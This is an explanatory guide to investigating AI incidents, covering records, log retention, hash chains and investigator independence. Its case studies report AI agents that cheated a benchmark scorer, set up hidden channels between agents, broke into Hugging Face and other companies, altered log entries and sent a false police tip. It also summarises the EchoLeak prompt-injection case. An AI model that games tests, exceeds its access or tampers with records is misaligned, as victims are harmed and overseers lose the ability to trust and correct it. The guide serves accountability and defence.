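# How to establish what an AI system did after an incident: independent investigation and adversarial review

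## What an investigation of an AI incident has to establish

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something the people running it have not authorised. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines "incident" more narrowly, as an event that has led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". An investigation has to establish which system was involved, what it did, why, and how likely it is to do the same again.

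Formal systems for reporting and analysing accidents are much less developed in AI than in aviation, healthcare and heavy industry. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which usually leave out the records that would reveal a cause. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report serious incidents that involve their AI if it poses a systemic risk. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for a "root cause analysis", but the EU had not yet described how to carry one out.

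### Agents and the records they leave

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as opening web pages, executing code or filling in forms. On each pass through the loop, the model reads its input, usually writes out its reasoning, and then either gives an answer or sends a command, known as a tool call, to outside software. The result comes back as text, which the model reads on the next pass. The code that runs this loop is called the scaffolding. It combines the user's request with the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and any tool results, and it passes each tool call to the right program.

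A run of this kind leaves records in several places. The transcript records the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and their results. The reasoning text is called the chain of thought, and Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. Separately from the transcript, software writes logs automatically as it runs. The log of a website that the agent visits typically records when a request arrived and what it contained, but it does not record the agent's task or the reasoning that preceded the request.

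### Four questions

A small incident illustrates the separate questions an investigation has to answer. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article in The Insider that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder through a form on a police website. The model claimed that it might have information on the case and that it remembered seeing someone in the area who fitted the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. Philadelphia police disclosed the incident in a press release.

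The police's own records contain the text of the tip, so they show part of what the agent did, but they cover only one website. Anthropic also reported that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site, which nobody could have learned from a police server.

An investigation also has to establish which system sent the tip. The police's record isn't enough, because a blank name field doesn't identify the sender and a person could have typed the same words. An investigator has to match that record with one from the developer, such as a tool call made at the same time with the same text.

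Investigators need the transcript, or something close to it, to work out why the agent sent the police a message through the form. The user might have asked the agent to check whether the form worked. Or the user might have asked only for a summary of the case, and the agent went on to use the form unprompted. The police would receive the same message either way, but the two explanations call for different fixes.

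To estimate how likely the system is to repeat the behaviour, an investigator has to run the model many times in similar situations and count how often the behaviour occurs. A single transcript, however complete, cannot establish this. The result is a propensity, meaning the rate of the behaviour across a stated range of situations, and it can change a great deal when that range changes.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

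An intrusion in July 2026 is unusually well documented, because the developer, the victim and outside investigators all published accounts of it. It began while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and this grew into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Much of the traffic was about ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. The agents also reached the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, an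 online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

The accounts came out over six weeks:

- 16 July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and on a more capable model that it had not released.
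- 27 July: Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), it covers 9 to 13 July with times to the minute.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a long *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report by Wijk and colleagues appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

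By 16 July, Hugging Face had worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and rebuilt a timeline of the attacker's actions, but it still wrote, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". It named two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Neither was right, because the agents came from a developer's own test.

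The purpose of the attack took longer to establish. Hugging Face could see the agent's commands but not its reasoning. In its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gave the same motive on 21 July with fewer reservations. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was still relaying basic questions, including whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking.

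Wijk and colleagues then had about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought, although agents had altered a few of the recorded tool calls. They concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. In its August summary, published the same day as their report, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, so the two reports differ in emphasis.

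There is less evidence about whether the behaviour would recur. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and the investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI built its own test and found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffolding and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. So far this figure comes only from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that outside researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour themselves.

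### Where causes can lie

An incident rarely has a single cause. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident analysis in aviation, which traces a crash back from the pilot's error to the supervision and the organisation behind it. For AI agents, they consider three kinds of cause. System factors are development and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task, and are closest to the incident in the chain of causes.

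| Category | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data | Users rate agreeable answers above correct ones, and the model learns to flatter |
| System | Learning methods | An edit to a model, intended to change one thing, makes it worse at others |
| System | System prompt | A changed instruction led xAI's chatbot Grok to raise one political topic in unrelated conversations |
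| System | Scaffolding | A scanner that should catch malicious instructions misses some |
| Contextual | Task definition | A user asks for a "concise" summary without giving a length |
| Contextual | Tools | A customer-support agent cannot reach the order history, so it gives generic advice |
| Contextual | Information | A web page contains text that diverts the agent from the user's request |
| Cognitive | Observation | A coding agent overlooks an existing part of the program and plans a duplicate |
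| Cognitive | Understanding | The agent misreads what a subscription is and omits recurring billing |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | The agent builds its own card-payment form although a safer ready-made one exists |
| Cognitive | Action execution | The agent writes the payment code but leaves out error handling |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for visible faults in an agent's behavior, without assuming that agents think as people do.

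Several factors can contribute to one incident. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to disclose private data. The scaffolding's failure to filter out the instructions was a system factor, and the hostile email in the inbox was a contextual one. The cognitive error may have been that the model mistook the instructions for the user's own, or that it recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories do not include enough information to tell which. Ezell and colleagues list evidence that would settle the question: activity logs with the email and the output, the model's reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences before and after the repair.

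More generally, they match records to causes. A developer's change logs are relevant to system factors, while user prompts and information about the tools are relevant to contextual ones. Reasoning traces and recorded actions can be relevant to any row of the table. Even with full access, investigators may remain unsure of the cause, at least when it lies in training. After an April 2025 update made GPT‑4o overly flattering, OpenAI could say only that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

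Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July. OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. This context helps explain why agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they were prepared to break into another company's systems to find one.

### Two designs

In an independent investigation, people who do not answer to the party under investigation reconstruct an incident from records, interviews and tests. In one such investigation, METR and Redwood analysed messages and transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers to work out what the agents had done.

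In adversarial review, people attack something to see whether it holds up. They may attack the AI system or the written account of what the system did, and these two activities have little in common beyond the adversarial attitude.

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave, to learn what it can be made to do. The term also covers searching for gaps in the defences around a system. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how David Rein, a red-teamer inside Anthropic, found weaknesses there that models could exploit. The wider METR study, which also covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, concluded that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals inside the companies. This kind of conclusion is about what could happen, and it would hold even if no model had ever tried.

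Attacking the account means looking for flaws in a set of findings, such as a claim stronger than its evidence supports, a gap in the records, or an explanation that nobody considered. METR has done comparable work on Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models rather than describe an incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the written report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's reviewers also had extensive private data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

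The METR and Redwood report on Hugging Face met similar informal criticism. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, since agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems outside the period under study. The objection does not undermine the findings about that period, but it limits what anyone can conclude from them about what agents did outside it.

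### What a system can do and what it did

Showing that a system can do something does not show that it did. If a red team got Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a police form in a hundred out of a hundred attempts, that would only make the model a plausible sender of the Philadelphia tip, because other models and people can fill in forms too. Establishing that a system did something, however, does show that it can. OpenAI reasoned in July that the intrusion showed that its models' cyber capabilities, until then demonstrated only in tests, also apply in real settings.

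A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is just as easy to misread. If an agent does something once in 10,000 runs, a tester who tries 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not seeing it. The tester may also use the wrong conditions. On OpenAI's own figures, the July behaviour might have been more than a hundred times rarer for anyone who tried to reproduce it with ChatGPT's public settings.

What a system would do given the chance is a separate question from what it can do and what it did. A model may be able to carry out an intrusion but rarely attempt one, or it may attempt intrusions often and fail. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) treats ability and willingness under separate headings, and measures willingness partly by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended.

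Tests can still help an investigation. If investigators cannot get a model to do what the intruder did under any conditions they try, that model is less likely to have been the intruder. If the behaviour disappears when they remove a suspected cause and run the model again, that supports the explanation. But to establish whether a particular agent sent a particular command on 11 July, investigators need records made at the time.

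## Securing the records and access to them

Some records of an incident disappear within seconds, while others survive for years. The lasting ones are usually on the servers of the company that built the model, where an outside investigator cannot reach them without help. The first job after an incident is to find out which records exist and who holds them, and to copy the short-lived ones before they are lost.

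### What each record can prove

Investigators need more kinds of record for an agent than they would for an ordinary program, and each kind leaves something open.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The order of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results | Whether a tool really did what its reply reported |
| Tool and server logs | That a request left or arrived, when, and under which account | The task and reasoning behind the request |
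| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions at the time | Whether the model followed them |
| Agent memory and retrieval store (documents that software searches for passages to give the model) | What saved text the agent could draw on, including text that an attacker planted | Whether the agent read a given entry, unless a log recorded it |
| Configuration | Which tools, permissions, filters and settings applied | Whether they worked as intended |
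| Model version | Which model investigators should test | Whether the provider changed the model under the same name |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Whether anyone altered the model, and how it behaves when run again | What it did on a particular day |
| Training data and change logs | Whether examples or updates could have taught the behaviour | Whether they did |
| Logs of affected third parties | What reached the victim's systems | Who sent it, and why |

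A transcript of the model alone may not show everything the system did, because filters and other components also act on the text. Ezell and colleagues recommend a separate log for each component, including any second model that checks the first one's answers. They also note that some relevant facts may not appear in any log of the agent's activity. If an agent works through a browser, for example, snapshots of the screen may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Investigators may also need to know where the agent's login details came from and what state a tool was in before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

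Timestamps let an investigator match a developer's transcript with a victim's log. In the Hugging Face incident, the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

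The relevant logs may also belong to companies that were neither the developer nor the target. The agents in that incident broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a staging ground for the attack. They also shared some files through outside services. A request to preserve logs that went only to OpenAI and Hugging Face would not have covered the logs held by Modal or those services.

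### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime follow an "order of volatility", which means that they collect the shortest-lived evidence first. An internet guideline known as RFC 3227 starts with a computer's processor and memory and ends with archived storage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

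1. Memory of the chips that run the model. New data may overwrite it during a request or just after, and current tools can rarely recover it.
2. The context window, meaning the full text that the model received, with the system prompt and any retrieved passages. Unless software logs this text, it usually goes when the request ends.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit. Only a capture that is already running can save them.
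4. Memory of the host computer, which holds the state of the agent software. Investigators can copy it, but tools for interpreting it are immature.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing. They are usually easy to copy if anyone switched logging on.
6. Retrieval stores, which change as people add, remove or re-index documents.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and the agent's memory.
8. Weights, which are stable and easy to copy for whoever holds them.
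9. Training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

A transcript preserves parts of several of these layers. Investigators cannot create one after the incident, so it exists only if someone had already set up software to save those parts.

The order is a proposal based on how AI systems work, without measured survival times, and company policy can change it. A log deleted after 30 days may disappear long before a document in a retrieval store changes. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins, or setting a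 longer one from the start where an agent handles something risky, such as a user's money.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe an "inversion" between how long evidence lasts and who can reach it. The victim may see only incoming traffic and must capture it at once. Training data lasts longest and may best explain a case of deliberate corruption, but the developer usually keeps it. Victims and users therefore depend on records that others had to create or still control.

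Repairs can destroy evidence too. By 26 June, before the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used a shared message board, other agents at OpenAI had one inside Artifactory, the internal service from which agents downloaded software packages. On 4 July the volume of agent activity caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which OpenAI says erased the messages. Wijk and colleagues later saw one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent discovers a message board, but for the days between 26 June and 6 July they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing. A copy of the old system, taken before the switch, would have let them check.

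### One incident at three levels of access

How much an investigator can establish depends on their access to the system. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds its deployment records, such as prompts, logs, tool calls and retrieval stores. White-box access also includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented incident through all three. A financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can search a retrieval store, read customer histories and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

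Several explanations are possible. An attacker may have corrupted the data used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). The retrieval store may contain a planted document, or the assistant may have read hidden instructions in other text. A model update or weak controls on the transaction tool could also be responsible.

A regulator with black-box access starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm chooses to provide. It can build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and show that the bad advice was systematic, but it can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the text the model received. The provider has also updated the model since the incident, so the regulator can't question the version that misled the clients.

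The firm has grey-box access, so it can compare its prompts, documents, tool calls and policy logs and rerun parts of the system, but it cannot examine the model itself. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, which weakens the case for a planted document. It also finds that the policy checks ran as configured, but this doesn't show that they were adequate, since they could have been badly designed.

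The model's provider has white-box access. It traces the steering to corrupted fine-tuning examples through training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples most influenced an output.

The table relates the results to the four questions an investigation has to answer. The last row is an inference from what each party can run.

| Question | Regulator (black-box) | Firm (grey-box) | Provider (white-box) |
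|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | A reported version name that it cannot verify | The version and settings in its own configuration | The deployed weights themselves |
| What did it do? | Gave harmful advice repeatedly | Gave the advice and made the transaction, with the inputs and tool calls for each | The same, if the firm shares its logs |
| Why? | Unresolved between the model and its inputs | Not the suspect document alone; the model remains unexamined | Probably corrupted fine-tuning examples |
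| How likely is a repeat? | A rate for the current version only | A rate for the current version with the firm's prompts and tools | A rate for the version involved, if the provider saved it |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the regulator's conclusion as low confidence, the firm's as medium and the provider's as high. They invented the incident and so chose its answer, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across real investigations. The "high" grade needs particular care because they warn elsewhere that attribution methods are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, and that the results are indications rather than proof. A real provider might find several suspicious sets of examples and be unable to choose between them.

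The party with the best access to the records is also the one whose product is under suspicion. In the example, the provider has a reason to blame the firm's tool controls, and the firm has a reason to blame the model. A regulator that receives only their conclusions cannot check them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise outsiders to ask for the underlying evidence before updates overwrite it, but no standard procedure yet requires a provider to hand it over.

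In practice, an investigator's access rarely fits one level. Hugging Face had detailed logs of its own servers but only a black-box view of the agents that attacked them. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts with the agents' reasoning, which is close to grey-box access, but they had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure because they could not retrieve it themselves. The set of transcripts grew over their three visits.

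### Keeping the model usable

Investigators need to run the model to estimate how likely a repeat is or to test a suspected cause. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, which it calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The outside investigators could not use it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model. The other 5% or so ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which the outside investigators could query.

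They could therefore read the main model's reasoning but not experiment on it. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks impossible to solve as intended. An obvious experiment would give the main model only solvable tasks and count how many agents still looked for a way to cheat. Another would remove the message board. Running these tests on GPT‑5.6 Sol would produce useful results about that model, but the main model may differ from it in the trait under investigation.

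A developer has good reason to lock away a model that has just broken into another company. Encrypting the model can still preserve the evidence, because whoever holds the key can restore it later. But an investigation needs the developer to take the model out of ordinary use while letting investigators run it in isolation. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the developer's premises or through a special interface, with the same model version and software environment as in the incident.

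A replay would need more than the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other things that can change its result, including the settings used to generate text, the random seed, the contents of retrieval stores and the state of the tools. A replay of the July incident would also need the shared package service and a large number of agents running at once, because one agent in an empty test environment would have no message board to find. Even with all of this, an exact copy may behave differently on a second run, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

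When a provider updates a model without changing its name, outsiders also have difficulty telling whether the model they are testing is the one involved in the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. A regulator could use this link to confirm that it was testing the right model. The two researchers present attestation as a missing capability, and the EU AI Act does not define it.

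### Making later changes visible

Investigators also have to show that nobody altered a record after they collected it. They usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a function computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An investigator can compute a transcript's hash on receiving it and again months later, and if the two match, the file hasn't changed.

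A log needs something more, because it keeps growing. In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, hashes 400 through 1,000 no longer match.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change entry 400 and recompute the remaining hashes. To make such changes detectable, the log's owner regularly sends the latest hash to a separate party, who stores it with the time. The recomputed chain won't match the stored hash. The separate party doesn't need to see the log, and the hash doesn't reveal its text. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that changes are possible but leave a visible mismatch, rather than tamper-resistant, which means hard to change.

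This method would have helped with the July message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by its own account, agents had obtained administrator permissions by 19 July on the computer cluster that ran Artifactory, where the board was stored. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy they received, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had sent hashes to a separate party as the messages appeared, anyone could have checked the earlier entries for changes.

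A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an agent interferes with the software that runs its tool calls, a false result can enter the log, and the chain will preserve it. The chain also can't reveal events that nobody logged, or protect the newest entries, which someone could delete before the next hash goes out. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it. In July, some agents worked out that they could edit log files inside their containers, the isolated environments in which they ran. They also concluded, correctly, that those files were not the authoritative record.

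Files that do not change, such as weights and training data, are simpler to secure because the holder only has to hash and sign them once. A retrieval store or an agent's memory changes over time, so investigators have to save a dated snapshot, which shows only what it contained at that moment. In both cases, investigators also keep a chain of custody, a list of everyone who handled the evidence and what they did with it. Whether a court admits the evidence depends on further rules.

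### Duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act sets detailed logging duties, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and do not yet apply. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after it goes on the market. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

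Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for logs controlled by deployers, the organisations that use a system.

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are:

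- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

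*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026. On paper, this duty starts more than a year before providers must keep the logs that would explain the incidents. The gap may matter less in practice, because the Omnibus also postponed most of the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

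The logging duties depend mainly on how a system is used, so even after 2027 they would probably not cover an internal cybersecurity test like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. A different part of the Act covers developers of the largest general-purpose models. According to the code of practice for that part, some information about an incident cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to set out what a report should contain when an attack compromises an agent. They suggest that the report's description of the agent could also serve for other incidents, including those in which the agent itself caused the harm. The record would include every message between agent and user, all reasoning text, every tool call with its arguments and response, and all data that the agent read or changed, with the source and version of any outside data.

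Many items on the list pair what the design allowed with what happened. A report would name the tools available and those the agent used, and describe the planned arrangement of agents and the one that formed during the run. It would also compare the autonomy the agent could have had with the autonomy it exercised. If a coding agent publishes private data, for instance, it matters whether a person approved the change or had authorised the agent to work alone. The report should also state who started the task, how it passed from one agent to another, and whose permissions the agent used for each tool call.

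The Act's logging articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues also think that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough, because an attacker can gradually plant harmful text in an agent's memory, and the logs of the first steps may be gone before anyone notices.

The July incident exposed a weakness in their list, which includes all messages between agents. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, so it would have had no reason to log their conversations. But the agents wrote to each other by creating folders in Artifactory's cache, and the contents of that cache became the main record of what they had said. A logging plan based on the intended design can miss channels that agents invent, so investigators also need general records of network and storage activity.

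More logging creates risks because full logs contain personal data and business secrets, as well as login tokens that could help a thief. Pustozerova and colleagues describe another risk, that someone might attack a company to make it reveal confidential information in the mandatory report. They therefore separate the evidence a company should store from the part it should disclose, but leave open how much belongs in each.

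### Late and missing records

Two investigations that did not involve AI agents show how much can depend on whether a record survives. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

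Within minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a package of data, including video and Autopilot's records, to Tesla's servers and deleted its local copy. Tesla later maintained that it did not have the package. Years after the crash, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The Associated Press reported at the time of the verdict that Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

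In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unknown how much the recovered data influenced the verdict. The data did give the plaintiffs a detailed record of the seconds before the impact that did not depend on the driver's memory or Tesla's account. They could get this record because the car's computer had survived and they were able to examine it. A person harmed by an agent that runs in a developer's data centre does not have a device like this to examine.

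The records in the Microsoft case were never found. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

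The US State Department discovered the intrusion in its own logs. It paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that recorded each time someone accessed a message, and one of the department's alerts picked up unusual access. Customers on cheaper licences did not have that record. The department could tell from its own logs that someone was reading its mail, but not how the intruder had obtained Microsoft's key.

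Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the key had ended up in a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure) and the hackers had taken it from there. Microsoft said it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its retention policies. It later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and corrected its account in March 2024. When the Board completed its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

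## Choosing investigators and protecting their independence

What the public learns about an incident depends partly on who investigates it and on what terms. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that its published explanation of the stolen key was inaccurate, but it corrected the text only about four months later, after the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction.

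### Five kinds of investigator

The developer of an AI system can start investigating at once and has the best access. It also decides whether to tell the public about the incident. According to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters made it public.

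A developer can also miss things without meaning to hide them. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems. It later realised that it had overlooked a set of sessions, which led it to a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The developer can instead hire a law firm or a security company. A hired firm has skills that the developer may lack and can see confidential material under contract, but it could lose a client if its findings displease the developer. An outside group that takes no fee, such as METR, doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything.

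A regulator can often demand documents whether or not the company agrees. But it may have approved the product or missed earlier warnings, in which case a full inquiry would also have to examine the regulator. A standing public board avoids this conflict because it only investigates and does not license products or punish companies.

An investigator's independence depends at least on who pays, who chooses the questions, who controls the data, and who controls the published text. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of investigator, though contracts and laws vary.

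| Investigator | Money | Questions | Data | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own | Its own choice | Direct access to nearly everything | It decides alone |
| Firm hired by the developer | Fee from the developer | Agreed in the contract | Whatever the client provides | The client usually decides |
| Unpaid outside group | Donations or grants | Negotiated with the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Negotiated, often with a right for the developer to redact |
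| Regulator | Public funds | Its choice, within its legal remit | It can often compel disclosure | It decides, subject to secrecy laws |
| Standing public board | Public funds | Its choice, within its legal remit | It can compel disclosure if the law allows | It decides, subject to secrecy laws |

An investigator can be independent in some ways but not others. The Cyber Safety Review Board took no money from Microsoft and wrote its own report, but it had no power to issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence), so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

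### The Gujarat audit trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial gives unusually direct evidence that the terms on which an investigator is hired can change the findings. Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have their emissions measured by an outside auditor. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

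Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random. They left 240 plants under the usual system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they tied part of the auditor's pay to accuracy.

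Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

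The researchers made the changes as a package, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the new source of money from that of the repeat measurements. Emissions readings are also easier to check than findings about an AI incident. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers, but no equivalent measurement shows why an agent broke into a server. Investigators of an AI incident may care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, but bias is harder to expose when findings depend on judgement.

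### The Cruise inquiry

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. They planned to show a video of the crash without explaining it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later.

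Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the regulators, and the firm brought in the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published their report in January 2024.

The lawyers' report strongly criticized their client. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, and the lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But they concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead the regulators. Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over.

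Federal prosecutors went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under an agreement that let it avoid a trial. The lawyers and the prosecutors may have applied different tests to different statements, so the admission does not prove that the lawyers slanted their findings. But anyone who relied on the January report alone would have had too favourable a view of Cruise on the question that mattered most to it legally.

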